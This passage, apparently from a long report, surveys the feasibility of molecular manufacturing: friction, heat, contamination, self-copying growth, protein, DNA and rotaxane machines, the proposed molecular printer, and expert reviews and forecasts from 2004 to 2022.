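Existing measurements are therefore consistent with friction anywhere from manageable to ruinous, and a real device would have many contacts. Running the factory slowly might help less than it seems, because if friction doesn't depend on speed, each product takes the same energy and the heat is only spread over a longer time. If friction rises with speed, slowing down also saves energy.

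The reactions also release heat. Each electronvolt released per atom comes to 8 million joules per kilogram, or 800 watts if the factory builds a kilogram in 10⁴ seconds. A reaction that released 2 eV per atom, roughly what Barrera and colleagues calculated for moving a hydrogen atom from silicon to carbon, would produce 1.6 kilowatts. A factory that worked ten times faster would have to remove heat ten times faster.

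Removing waste is a smaller problem but needs its own machinery. Acetylene, a likely raw material, has one hydrogen atom for each carbon, so making a kilogram of pure diamond from it would leave about 83 grams of hydrogen, which fills a cubic metre as gas. Tools would have to remove the hydrogen, and conveyors or pumps would have to carry it out without letting anything else in.

### Keeping stray molecules out

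Reactive tools need a space with almost no stray molecules. *Remaining Technical Challenges* estimates that in a good laboratory vacuum (a billionth of a torr), an exposed reactive site lasts about 1,000 seconds before a stray molecule hits it. A tool exposed for a microsecond per operation would be hit about once in 10⁹ operations. That rate is low enough for the error rate of one in 10⁸ that Drexler set for his minimal assembler, but a million times too high for his target of one in 10¹⁵.

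Small sealed spaces can do better. At the same pressure, a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres contains on average about a third of a molecule, and the space is empty once any molecule in it has stuck to something. But a small box has a large wall area for its volume, so the main danger becomes molecules that come off the walls, leak through the seals or arrive with the raw material. Freitas and Merkle also ask how readily hydrogen would diffuse through the diamond itself.

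Jones thinks the hardest part is getting raw material into the factory. A computer chip made in an ultra-clean plant can work in a dusty office because it is completely sealed, and only electrical signals go in and out. A molecular factory has to let molecules in. Cells do this with selective pumps, but Jones argues that these pumps work because they are flexible, and that they only need to be right most of the time. For example, a cell can use a pump that distinguishes calcium from sodium only fairly well. A molecular factory needs a pump made of rigid parts that almost never admits water or oxygen, and *Nanosystems* offers only a rough sketch of one.

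In the discussion below his 2005 post, Jones added that thermodynamics forbids perfectly efficient separation by osmosis. This is true, but a factory doesn't need perfection. Reducing an impurity's concentration by a factor of 10¹⁵ takes at least about 0.9 eV per molecule kept out, which is a modest amount of energy. The hard part is designing a binding site selective enough to do this, or a series of less selective ones, and keeping them from clogging.

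No shielding can keep out all radiation. Natural background radiation deposits very roughly a thousandth of a joule per kilogram each year. If every 30 eV of that energy caused one damaging hit, a minimal assembler would be hit only about once in 12,000 years, because it is so small. A set of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ of them would take nearly 7,000 hits a second. Real hits cluster along the track of a particle, so fewer machines would be damaged, but each more severely. The design of an individual machine could therefore leave radiation out of account, but the factory would need spare devices and a way to stop broken ones from jamming their neighbours.

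### What self-copying requires

To copy itself without help, a system has to make every part it contains and every tool it uses to make those parts. Even a small gap limits the whole system. If a factory could make everything except its motors, and motors were 1% of its mass, it would need 10,000 tonnes of molecular motors from elsewhere to grow to a million tonnes. In their list, Freitas and Merkle call for a "minimal toolset" of reactions sufficient to build simple diamond structures, and refer to proposals from 1997 and 2007. A full factory would also have to make its bearings, pumps, seals and wiring.

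Freitas and Merkle describe an assembler, designed by Merkle, that receives its instructions from outside as pressure signals. Merkle's design fills the interior with neon because the signals cannot cross a vacuum, and uses neon rather than helium because its larger atoms are easier to seal in. Such a machine is simpler than one that stores its own instructions, and it stops working when the signals stop.

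Freitas and Merkle list counterexamples to the claim, sometimes made by critics, that artificial systems cannot copy themselves at all. In 1998 Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, opened a factory where large robots assembled about 1,000 smaller ones a year, and in 2002 researchers built a self-copying machine from LEGO. An industrial economy as a whole also makes most of its own parts.

These examples refute the general claim, but they are weak evidence about a molecular factory. The robots started from finished robot parts and the LEGO machine from finished bricks, so the hardest step, making the parts, was already done. An economy makes its own parts, but it needs millions of people. Only living things make all their own parts from simple chemicals without help. Freitas and Merkle also extrapolated from the 45 years between the first simple self-copying blocks, in 1957, and the LEGO machine.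 Researchers had assembled living amoebas by hand from the parts of other amoebas in 1970 and 1974, so the same interval suggested a first molecular assembler between 2015 and 2019, but none appeared.

### Why the machines stay in a factory

A free-living replicator has to carry all its own manufacturing equipment, along with a power supply, pumps and a protective wall. The walls alone make this design wasteful. If 2.5 × 10¹⁵ assemblers were each a cube 100 nanometres on a side, their outer walls would total about 150 square metres, all of which would have to keep out water and oxygen. A factory of the same capacity in a box 10 centimetres on a side would have 0.06 square metres of outer wall.

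Single-purpose devices are also faster and simpler than a general-purpose arm. They are safer too, because a device that only attaches one kind of molecule cannot survive or multiply outside the factory. Manufacturing capacity can still grow rapidly, as long as the factory as a whole can make another factory.

### The arithmetic of growth

At 20 million carbon atoms each, the 2.5 × 10¹⁵ devices would weigh about a gram in total, so a one-kilogram factory could use the rest of its mass for conveyors, motors, frames and cooling. The problem is making that many devices, which only repeated doubling can do.

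Growing from the mass of a bacterium, about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, to one kilogram is an increase of 10¹⁵, which takes about 50 doublings. The time needed then depends on the doubling time:

| Time for one doubling | Time from 10⁻¹⁵ kg to 1 kg |
|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 14 hours |
| 1 hour | 2 days |
| 1 day | 7 weeks |
| 1 month | 4 years |

The starting size makes little difference, since a seed a thousand times heavier saves only ten doublings. Failed copies matter more, but they slow growth rather than stop it. If half of all copies fail and the failures do no harm, each round multiplies the working machines by 1.5 instead of 2, and the same growth takes 85 rounds. If only one copy in ten works, it takes about 360. Growth stops if machines make, on average, fewer than one working replacement before they break down.

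The table starts with a first self-copying machine, which people would have to build some other way. At the pace of today's microscopes, about one operation a minute, placing 20 million atoms two at a time would take 19 years even if nothing went wrong. The table's figures also hold only if raw material, power and cooling keep up, which gets harder as the factory grows.

### Working examples, simulations and gaps

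Several requirements have working examples in cells, but cells meet them with soft parts in water. For a hard, dry factory the position is less advanced:

| Requirement | In living cells | In hard, dry machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Low-friction sliding | Yes | Working examples in graphite, gold on graphite and nested carbon nanotubes, at low speeds |
| Clean working space | Not needed | Working examples in laboratory vacuum chambers |
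| Gears and bearings made of diamond | No | Simulations only |
| Small parts that keep their shape | Yes, as folded proteins | Mostly simulations, some of which show rearrangement |
| Motor | Yes | An outline, with no design that specifies every atom |
| Selective intake for raw material | Yes, but imperfect | A sketch |
| Copying from simple chemicals | Yes | Neither a working example nor a full simulation |
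| Complete factory | No | Neither a working example nor a full simulation |

The motor and the intake stand out because they have been neither built nor designed in detail. Jones asked for detailed designs of both in 2005, and Freitas and Merkle still request them in their list, last modified in September 2024. Proponents blame a lack of money, and Freitas and Merkle told Jones that diamond nanomachinery had received "zero years" of intense research. Jones disagreed, pointing out that both men had held research posts in the field and that more than 1,300 papers had cited Eigler's 1990 work on moving atoms. But much of that research concerned surfaces and single molecules, and very little went into designing motors or pumps for a factory.

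## The route through proteins and DNA

Cells already contain molecular motors and selective pumps, and nobody has designed equivalents for a dry factory. Drexler's 1981 plan therefore starts with designed proteins that work in water, and uses each set of tools to build a stiffer set. A test tube can hold trillions of these machines working at once, whereas a scanning microscope has one tip. Richard Jones, who disagrees with Drexler about diamond machinery, also prefers this starting point. Of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed, Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about scanning microscopes.

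Drexler wrote in 1981 that anyone who denied that the plan would work had to defend at least one of three claims: that people will never learn to design proteins, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build machines out of anything harder. Experiments have since refuted the first claim and weakened the second, but they provide very little evidence about the third.

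### How a ribosome makes a protein

The ribosome reads the order of a protein's amino acids from a copy of a gene. This copy is a strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. Each group of three units on the strand, called a codon, stands for one amino acid.

1. Small carrier molecules, each loaded with one amino acid, drift into the ribosome at random. Every carrier has three units that pair with a particular codon.
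2. A carrier that pairs badly usually falls out. The ribosome then splits a fuel molecule, which gives any wrong carrier still in place a second chance to leave.
3. The new amino acid bonds to the growing chain.
4. The ribosome moves three units along the strand, and the empty carrier drifts away.

A bacterial ribosome adds up to about 20 amino acids a second and uses the wrong one roughly once in 1,000 to 10,000 additions. It achieves this accuracy despite weak pairing because it checks each carrier twice. If each check lets through one wrong carrier in a hundred, only one in 10,000 passes both. Drexler stated the general rule in 1981, that the final error rate is roughly the raw error rate multiplied by the fraction of errors the check misses. For a chain of 300 amino acids, an error rate of one in 10,000 gives a perfect copy 97% of the time, and one in 1,000 gives a perfect copy 74% of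 the time. Cells tolerate these errors because many substitutions are harmless and other machinery destroys badly folded chains.

The ribosome also helps copy itself. Its protein parts contain about 7,500 amino acids, so one ribosome could make the protein for another in a little over six minutes, though other enzymes have to make its RNA. Some bacteria can copy themselves completely in about 20 minutes, well under the 10⁴ seconds Drexler set as the doubling time for his factory. Cells therefore prove that both programmed manufacture and fast self-copying from simple chemicals are possible.

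The ribosome is much weaker evidence for a stiff, dry, general-purpose machine. It relies on random motion to bring its ingredients and makes only one kind of bond, always at the end of a chain, which then gets its shape by folding in water. It performs 20 operations a second, 50,000 times slower than Drexler's target for a single device. Drexler pointed out that a fast enzyme needs only about a millionth of a second per reaction, but that enzyme repeats one simple reaction and doesn't read instructions as the ribosome does.

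### Designing proteins to order

Drexler argued that engineers could design new proteins even though chemists in 1981 could not predict how natural ones fold, because design is the easier task. Evolution removes a mutation only if it stops the protein from working, so natural proteins accumulate mutations until they are barely stable and their folding is hard to predict. An engineer can choose sequences that fold strongly. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

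He was right in principle, but nobody had a good way to find those sequences. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, a March 2024 post to his subscribers, Drexler described the 40 years after his article as disappointing. He thinks deep learning then removed the obstacle. In a typical method, one program generates a shape for the protein's backbone, a second picks a sequence that should fold into it, and a third independently predicts that sequence's structure. The designers make only the proteins whose predicted structure matches the intended shape.

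The best-measured task is designing a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target. In 2023 Watson and colleagues used their new program, RFdiffusion, to make 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% of the designs bound. Older methods often had success rates well below 1%. In 2025 Pacesa and colleagues reported that 10% to 100% of the designs from their program, BindCraft, succeeded, depending on the target, with an average of about 46%.

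At a success rate of 19%, a laboratory has to make 15 designs to have a 95% chance that at least one works. At 46%, it has to make five. Laboratories commonly test about a hundred proteins at a time, so one round of testing is often enough to find a binder, a protein that sticks to its target. A machine part must also let go of its target and fit with its neighbours.

Enzymes are harder to design than binders because they have to hold a few atoms in the right place at every stage of a reaction. The standard test is the Kemp elimination, a simple ring-opening reaction that no natural enzyme is known to have evolved for. An enzyme designed for it by computer around 2010 needed 17 rounds of mutation and screening to become efficient. In 2025 Listov and colleagues reached an efficiency of the same order of magnitude without those rounds. They chose the changes by computation, though they still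 made and tested their designs. The same year Lauko and colleagues designed enzymes from scratch to cut ester bonds, a reaction with several steps. Their best enzyme was about as efficient as an average natural enzyme, but the best natural enzymes are at least a thousand times more efficient.

These results contradict the claim that people will never design proteins. They are less relevant to whether designed proteins can act as machines, because most are designed to hold still. Courbet, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies*, went further and designed rings that fit around axles. The parts assembled as planned in the test tube and inside cells, and microscope images showed the rings at different angles on their axles. In 2023 Praetorius and colleagues designed hinges that switch between two shapes when another molecule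 binds to them.

Neither design is a motor. Heat moves the rings in Courbet and colleagues' design from one position to another, but nothing makes them turn one way more than the other. A motor must use fuel in a way that favours forward steps over backward ones, as a bacterium's rotary motor does. Making a designed axle do this would require designing an enzyme and a moving part that work together, which is harder than designing either alone.

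A commenter in *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, a LessWrong forum discussion, asks why protein engineering never took over non-biological industry as people once expected. Companies that split water to make hydrogen still use iridium, a very scarce metal, and no longer talk about using engineered enzymes instead. The complaint is reasonable because proteins tend to be fragile and take up a lot of space per reactive site. A tool that only has to build the next tool does not need to last for years in a chemical plant, but a protein that works in a test is still some way from being dependable machinery.

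### Building with DNA

DNA is a poor material for enzymes, but it is excellent for frames because its four units pair by a simple rule, A with T and C with G. A designer can therefore predict which strands will stick together without a program like AlphaFold.

In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short strands fold one long strand of about 7,000 bases into a planned shape and hold it there. Each short strand pairs with two or more distant parts of the long one and pulls them together. Rothemund's shapes were about 100 nanometres across, with details down to about 6 nanometres. Yields depended heavily on the design, as about 90% of his rectangles were well formed but only around one in eight of his squares were. Later groups joined many origami pieces into objects hundreds of nanometres across. Folding takes minutes to days, and all the strands in the tube fold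 at once, so one batch contains billions or trillions of copies.

In 2010, Nadrian Seeman's group built a small assembly line on a DNA origami tile. *DNA Walkers for Biosensing Development* describes its modules: the tile, a DNA walker that moves across it, and three DNA machines that hold gold particles as cargo. The experimenters could set each machine to deliver its particle or keep it, so the walker could finish with any of eight combinations of cargo. This is programmed assembly, but the parts were ready-made particles several nanometres wide, and the experimenters drove each step by adding DNA strands.

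Other DNA machines carry bigger loads or need less outside control. The walker in *A plasmonic nanorod that walks on DNA origami* is a gold rod 35 nanometres long and 10 wide, on a platform measuring 58 by 42 nanometres. In 2017, Thubagere and colleagues built a robot that moves at random over an origami surface, picks up two kinds of molecule and drops each kind at its own destination. Each 6-nanometre step took about five minutes, and sorting six molecules took about a day. Roughly 80% of the cargo reached the right place.

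Random wandering and strand-swapping make these machines slow. Kopperger and colleagues avoided both in 2018 with a DNA arm 25 nanometres long that swings in an electric field. It moved to a new position in milliseconds, and an operator could steer it by computer. The field acts on every arm in the sample the same way, which suits mass production of one object but makes it hard to control arms individually.

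DNA's main weakness as a construction tool is its softness. Funke and Dietz measured this in 2016 with an origami hinge that sets the distance between two molecules. They could change the average distance in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres, but heat made the actual distance vary by about 0.5 nanometres either way, too much to hold the molecules with atomic precision. That is around 25 times the variation that a holder with a stiffness of 10 N/m would allow at room temperature.

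### Small machines that follow a program

Chemists have also made machines much smaller than a protein. The best-known one, reported by David Leigh's group in 2013, is a rotaxane, a ring-shaped molecule threaded on a molecular axle. Amino acids attached along the axle block the ring's way. When the ring reaches one, a reactive group on the ring pulls it off and adds it to a growing chain, and the ring can then slide on to the next. The order of the amino acids on the axle determines their order in the product.

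The first version joined three amino acids into a short protein chain, taking about 12 hours to add each one. Around 10¹⁸ copies ran at the same time and made milligrams of product. Together they made more than 20 trillion additions a second, compared with about one a minute for a scanning microscope.

| Machine | One operation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial ribosome | adds an amino acid | 0.05 seconds |
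| Leigh's synthesiser | adds an amino acid | about 12 hours |
| DNA sorting robot | takes a 6-nanometre step | about 5 minutes |
| Electrically driven DNA arm | swings to a new position | milliseconds |
| Drexler's target device | carries out a reaction | a millionth of a second |

Progress since 2013 has been modest. According to the review *Tangled Tail of Mechanically Interlocked Peptides*, the record for ordinary protein chains is still four amino acids in sequence from a single axle. *Active template synthesis* reports that two of the machines working in one pot made a chain of ten. It also reports that chemists have extended the idea to building blocks joined by carbon–carbon bonds, the kind Drexler's plan needs for diamond.

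Unlike a ribosome, Leigh's machine uses up its instructions as it works, because the amino acids on its axle are both the instructions and the raw material. A ribosome leaves the RNA strand intact, so the same strand can direct the making of many proteins. To make a different product with Leigh's machine, chemists have to synthesize a different axle, which takes about as much skill as making the product directly.

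*Tangled Tail of Mechanically Interlocked Peptides* describes a version that gathered up to twelve copies of the amino acid leucine from a plastic chain. The product coiled into a helix that catalyzed another reaction. The staged path needs many steps like this, in which a molecular machine makes a working part for further chemistry. But the product was a single amino acid repeated, and it could not build another machine.

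Leigh's group has also made a molecular arm that picks up a small molecule at one end of a platform, swings round and puts it down about 2 nanometres away. In 2016 the arm moved between 79% and 85% of the molecules. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* applies the method to short protein chains. The cargo stays bonded to the machine throughout, so it cannot swap with other molecules in the liquid. Chemists move the arm by changing the solution, for example its acidity, and each change moves every arm in the flask.

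The word "assembler" can be misleading in this field. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* applies Drexler's term to clusters of soap-like molecules that form by themselves, replicate and then begin to produce long chains. The clusters don't put molecules in chosen places. The same paper describes catalytic molecular machines as "practically still at the proof of concept stage".

### The molecular printer

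As the next step, Drexler proposes a device he compares to a 3D printer. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) describes its printing head, which would be made of self-assembled biological molecules and would move along three axes in steps of about a nanometre, using motors controlled by flashes of light. The head would strip a protective chemical group from a chosen spot on the workpiece, and a building block drifting in the liquid would then bond there, so the head would not carry any material itself.

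In 2016 Drexler and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone held a workshop on the idea, sponsored in part by the US Department of Energy. Their proposed building blocks would each contain a few hundred atoms, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016). Chemists can make such blocks in bulk, so the printer only has to put them in order.

Bigger blocks also tolerate more jitter. Suppose a head's position varies by 0.5 nanometres, as in Funke and Dietz's hinge, and the head makes a mistake whenever it strays more than halfway to the next site. It would drift too far towards a given neighbour about one time in six if the sites were 1 nanometre apart, and about three times in ten million if they were 5 nanometres apart. Shaping the blocks to fit only in the right position would help with the closer spacing, because the fit can correct a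 head that is slightly off.

A printer would also need fewer kinds of parts than DNA origami. In self-assembly, every part has to encode where it belongs, so a complicated object needs hundreds of different parts. A printer gets that information from outside, so it can use the same few kinds of blocks everywhere. Drexler and Marblestone expected a few milligrams of components to yield about a trillion printers, all responding to the same signals.

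Most workshop participants also concluded that people could probably make anything a first printer could make more easily by self-assembly, so they would have to justify funding the printer as a milestone. Marblestone estimated the cost at about $50 million over five years, and Drexler's figures come to $30 million to $100 million. Both wanted several laboratories working on each problem because any one attempt had a considerable chance of failing. Foresight Institute's *Molecular 3D printer parts and systems brainstorm*, a later set of notes, says "nobody has done it yet" about the precision such a printer could reach with DNA origami parts.

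Drexler told the same interviewers that he knew of no promising way to reach his goal with scanning microscopes, partly because individual reactions were unreliable when they worked at all. The Canadian experiments of 2026 have weakened that reason, since their tools succeeded more than 90% of the time on a coated surface. His other reason, which still holds, was that a microscope controls its tool through large machinery attached to it, so nobody can run a trillion of them together.

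### From soft machines to hard ones

Nobody has used a machine made of protein or DNA to build a strong covalent solid to an atomic design. The 1981 article covered this step in a few sentences. In 2015 Drexler said he had still not written extensively about the move from machines that work in liquid to machines that work without it. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones found it "completely unclear" how anyone would make the move, though he said he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

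Drexler answers that the move can happen in stages. Water brings a molecular machine its ingredients, turns them until they fit, and carries waste away. He would keep these benefits as long as possible and replace them one at a time. An early machine might control where a molecule goes while random motion still turns it the right way round. Later versions would control its orientation too. Each generation would then need to be only a little stiffer and drier than the one before.

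Some of the materials for such a sequence exist. Christian Schafmeister, a chemist at Temple University, makes blocks called spiroligomers from rings that share atoms, so no part of the molecule can twist against the rest. They hold their shape without folding, and chemists build them much as they build short proteins. A machine that linked them could make something stiffer than protein while still working in water. Schafmeister struggled to fund some of this work even when he presented the blocks as catalysts.

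Enzymes also show that water is less of a barrier to highly reactive chemistry than Smalley supposed. In 2016 Kan and colleagues altered a bacterial protein until it joined carbon to silicon, a bond that no known organism makes. The reaction goes through a carbene, a carbon atom with two of its bonds missing, which would normally react with almost anything nearby. The protein holds the carbene on an iron atom inside a pocket until it reacts with the silicon compound. Drexler had proposed this kind of shielding in 1981, noting that enzymes can protect reactive groups from the surrounding water. However, the product was a small molecule, and such a pocket could not enclose the face of a crystal.

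Living things can make hard solids in water. Single-celled algae called diatoms use proteins to help build patterned shells of silica, the material of glass. Engineers can do something similar with metal. *Review of the Electrical Characterization of Metallic Nanowires on DNA Templates* describes how researchers attach gold particles to DNA and then deposit more gold until the particles merge into a wire. In both cases, soft molecules control where the solid forms but not where each atom inside it goes, so atomic precision is lost at the stage where Drexler needs it.

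The strongest reason for doubt is that mistakes in building diamond would be hard to correct. DNA origami forms reliably because its bonds are weak, so a strand that pairs in the wrong place soon shakes loose and can pair again. A wrong carbon–carbon bond stays in place at room temperature, so the strength that makes diamond attractive also prevents this kind of error correction. The ribosome suggests a partial solution, since it also makes strong bonds but checks each ingredient before bonding it. However, it does so by checking the ingredient's carrier, which has a distinctive shape, and the small reactive fragments that would build diamond have little for a checking device to recognize.

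A scanning microscope holds its tool more stiffly than any protein could, yet it still has to work in a vacuum on a specially prepared surface. A protein arm would carry out the same reaction on the same surface less precisely. Its advantage is that people could have trillions of them, but that helps only after somebody has found reactions that tolerate a soft arm. This suggests that several generations of machines would use larger blocks and gentler chemistry, and that diamond would come last, if at all.

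According to Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, Jones would stop well before that point and build on the methods that cells use. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* contrasts the working machinery of cells with people's limited success in building the kind of hard nanomachines Drexler first envisaged. The comparison is a little unfair, because far more people work on proteins and DNA, but it does mean that soft machines might themselves turn out to be the useful ones. They could make medicines and catalysts and copy themselves, but only at temperatures and with materials that proteins tolerate.

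Drexler's estimate became more cautious even as protein design improved. He wrote in a 2024 post that the path is open but the chain of developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices after protein engineering. He expects design to be the bottleneck and the speed of progress to depend on AI. Yudkowsky goes further and expects a superhuman AI to complete the stages quickly. Protein design gives them some support, since programs made it routine after decades of slow work. But those programs learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured one by one, and no such collection exists for the intermediate machines on Drexler's path.

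## What expert reviews and forecasts have concluded

Four groups reviewed the prospects for molecular manufacturing between 2004 and 2015, and people on both sides of the dispute still cite their reviews. The reviews are easy to misquote because their claims differ greatly in strength. A scientist who calls an assembler impossible means that the laws of nature rule it out. One who says there is no evidence that it is possible is describing the published research, which may be thin. One who says that nobody can yet predict its performance accepts that something of the kind might work, but doesn't know whether it would be fast, accurate or efficient enough to be useful.

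### The British academies, 2004

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society, the country's academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the benefits and risks of nanotechnology. In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the academies called for research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to limit exposure to them. They discussed molecular machines on only two pages, and did so largely because of public fears about grey goo.

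GiveWell reprints those passages. The academies relied on the Drexler–Smalley letters, a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Whitesides doubted that an assembler could manage the energy its reactions would absorb and release.

In the main text, the academies wrote that they had found "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed journals. In an annex, they went further and wrote that most scientists believed a self-copying mechanical robot was impossible, though they cited no survey. Their own strongest statement against it was that the properties of matter at this scale "appear to be incompatible" with such a technology. They ended the annex more mildly, concluding that making such a robot was "well beyond the current state of knowledge".

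The robot in the annex picks atoms out of its surroundings and can make any object, including itself. It is at best the assembler of 1986, not the factory in *Nanosystems*. One of the academies' arguments, that atoms in the surrounding gas or liquid would bombard the assembler and severely limit its accuracy, applies only to a robot that floats freely. If an arm and its workpiece share a frame, the spread in the arm's position depends only on temperature and stiffness, regardless of what is striking the arm.

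### The US National Research Council, 2006

Congress requested the American review in the 2003 nanotechnology act, asking only about "molecular self-assembly". The National Research Council appointed a committee of 23 people, mostly from universities and companies, under James Williams of Ohio State University. The committee held a workshop with outside experts in February 2005.

In the "Molecular Self-Assembly" chapter of *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's committee considered whether self-assembly could be used to make materials, which are the same throughout, and devices, whose parts have separate jobs. Its example was a lump of brass and a brass door lock. The committee answered yes for both because manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors. It then chose to ask a broader question, whether people could build manufacturing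 systems that make complex products with molecular precision.

Some of the committee's evidence came from chip-making, where the newest plants at the time made features 90 nanometres wide. It calculated that if manufacturers kept halving that width about every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2045. It saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning at that scale, but warned that economics might end the trend and that silicon transistors would not work if shrunk towards the size of atoms.

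The committee also wrote that many scientists expect people eventually to build "nearly any stable chemical structure" from the bottom up. This doesn't necessarily contradict what the British academies said about scientific opinion, because the academies were writing about a self-copying robot and the committee about any combination of methods that might produce a given structure. Both groups described scientific opinion without counting how many scientists held the views they reported.

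Making large objects cheaply is a harder goal. The committee said it would require a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. It accepted that Drexler had offered technical arguments for all three, and it identified no specific flaw in them. This is weak support for Drexler, because the committee devoted only four pages to the subject, which is little room to check a book of calculations. It found his proposals hard to evaluate because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the range of reactions, the error rate, the speed and the efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it said much the same about the best research path.

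The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations and connect them to the theory. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee as wanting experiments to supply "ground truth for abstract models". Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that people had pressed for a negative conclusion, and that the recommendation was missing from the executive summary and attracted little attention. Drexler has a stake in the matter, and the committee did not reach a negative conclusion even if there was such pressure.

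### The roadmap, 2007

The next group set out to find a route to molecular manufacturing rather than to judge whether it was feasible. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) is named after their term for molecular-scale systems that make other useful materials and devices. Battelle is a non-profit research organisation that manages several US national laboratories. The project began with a $250,000 grant from the Waitt Family Foundation, according to *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2005).

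The working groups for the Nanotechnology Roadmap included more than 70 scientists, theorists and business leaders, according to KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology Roadmap officially released* (2008). Three national laboratories hosted workshops (Drexler, *Nanotechnology roadmap published*, 2007). Participants' papers listed by the Foresight Institute (2007) cover protein engineering, DNA, and building diamondoid with scanning probes, and one is about the limits of bottom-up assembly.

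The Foresight Nanotech Institute described the roadmap as "a first attempt to lay out a step-by-step course of development". The roadmap is evidence that some scientists at national laboratories took the goal seriously enough to plan for it, but it was not an independent test of feasibility, since Drexler himself worked on it.

Drexler admitted in 2014 that it had little visible impact. He suggested that it had the wrong sponsors, lacked influential participants and made unfocused recommendations. Proponents also disagreed about whether to start with proteins and DNA or with a microscope tip.

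### Open Philanthropy, 2015

Open Philanthropy conducted a deliberately shallow review of whether the subject deserved a grant-maker's attention as a possible source of global catastrophe. Nick Beckstead, who disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford, prepared the review from the earlier reports and conversations with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone. The reviewers did not try to judge the technical arguments themselves.

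One review concluded that there was "no scientific consensus on whether APM [atomically precise manufacturing] is feasible in principle", and identified no generally accepted proof or refutation. Most of the five people interviewed for it found some form of the technology plausible. Even Moriarty, a sceptic, had said in 2011 that single-atom chemistry driven by mechanical force was "demonstrably valid", though he doubted that it would extend to most materials or to large objects. Five people are too few to represent scientific opinion, especially when two were leading proponents, but the interviews show that some well-informed critics were not claiming impossibility.

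| Claim | Who made it | What it was about |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The British academies, as the belief of most scientists | A self-copying robot |
| No evidence that it is possible | The British academies, as their own finding | Molecular machines that build materials atom by atom |
| Performance not yet predictable | The National Research Council | Large-scale manufacturing by guided reactions |
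| No consensus on feasibility | Open Philanthropy | Atomically precise manufacturing |

### An estimate for 2040

Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities with a relevant doctorate, put numbers on the question in 2022, after the equivalent of about nine months' full-time work on it. He gave advanced nanotechnology a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. (He added about 3% for the case in which such AI does come first.)

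Snodin's definition of advanced nanotechnology was less demanding than Drexler's. The machinery would have to make a wide range of complex, high-performance products for roughly $1,000 a kilogram or less, and produce its own weight in products within about three days. Drexler's target of 10⁴ seconds is 26 times faster. Snodin also allowed machines that were not especially stiff and did not rely mainly on mechanical positioning.

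He was unsure whether the technology was feasible. He thought there was a 50% chance that stiff, fast machines working in a vacuum were possible. If they were, he gave them a 10–50% chance of also meeting his standards for cost and output, which gives 5–25% overall. Allowing for other designs raised his estimate to between 20% and 70%.

Most of his doubt about 2040 came from slow progress. He guessed that researchers had covered about a tenth of the distance in 35 years, and at that rate the rest would take another 315. But his median date, assuming the technology is feasible, was about 2110, so he expected progress to be three to four times faster than before. He noted that the first steps have few commercial uses, which gives companies little reason to pay for them. He was more optimistic about other factors. He found Drexler's route through proteins plausible, thought a well-funded project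 might appear, and expected AI to improve molecular modelling.

Snodin called these numbers unstable guesses. One critic told him that the chance without transformative AI was below one in 10,000, because no current research programme led to the technology and 2040 was only about three generations of doctoral students away. The critic also thought the lack of published refutations meant little, since a scientist who decides that Drexler's idea won't work gains nothing by writing a paper about it. Snodin still counted the lack of good rebuttals as some evidence for feasibility. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, so the evidence constrains them very little.

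### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several of the dates proponents predicted have passed. In 2004 Jones quoted the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's claim that a fabricator within a decade was "plausible – maybe even sooner". Jones replied that this would be highly implausible even if all the underlying science were already settled. No fabricator had appeared by 2014. Freitas and Merkle's extrapolation from earlier self-copying machines, which pointed to 2015–2019, also failed.

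The Nanofactory Collaboration, Freitas and Merkle's research network, scheduled the first three stages of its programme for completion by 2023 and commercial nanofactories for 2030. In September 2024, Freitas and Merkle's list of unsolved problems still included a minimal set of reactions and a detailed motor design. Meeting the 2030 date would require going from patterns of 18 carbon atoms to a commercial nanofactory in about four years.

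Proponents later attached conditions to their forecasts. Drexler said in 2014 that success would be "hard to rule out" within ten years of starting a well-funded, well-focused programme. Phoenix thought that a secret government project might take as little as ten years. No such programme is known to have begun, so these forecasts have not failed. But they are of little use for planning, because Drexler's would be hard to prove wrong even if someone had funded the programme.

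The sceptics' forecasts have been more accurate so far. Marblestone said in 2014 that dangers from molecular manufacturing were extremely unlikely to arise within ten years, and he was right. Moriarty thought that, on an optimistic view, microscopists might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, around the mid-2040s. He thought advanced manufacturing was extremely unlikely before then. The Canadian experiments have produced flat carbon patterns and a shallow pit in silicon, so microscopists could still reach his first milestone early. However, forecasts that a radically new technology won't arrive within ten years are usually right, so the sceptics' record doesn't show that they understood the obstacles better.

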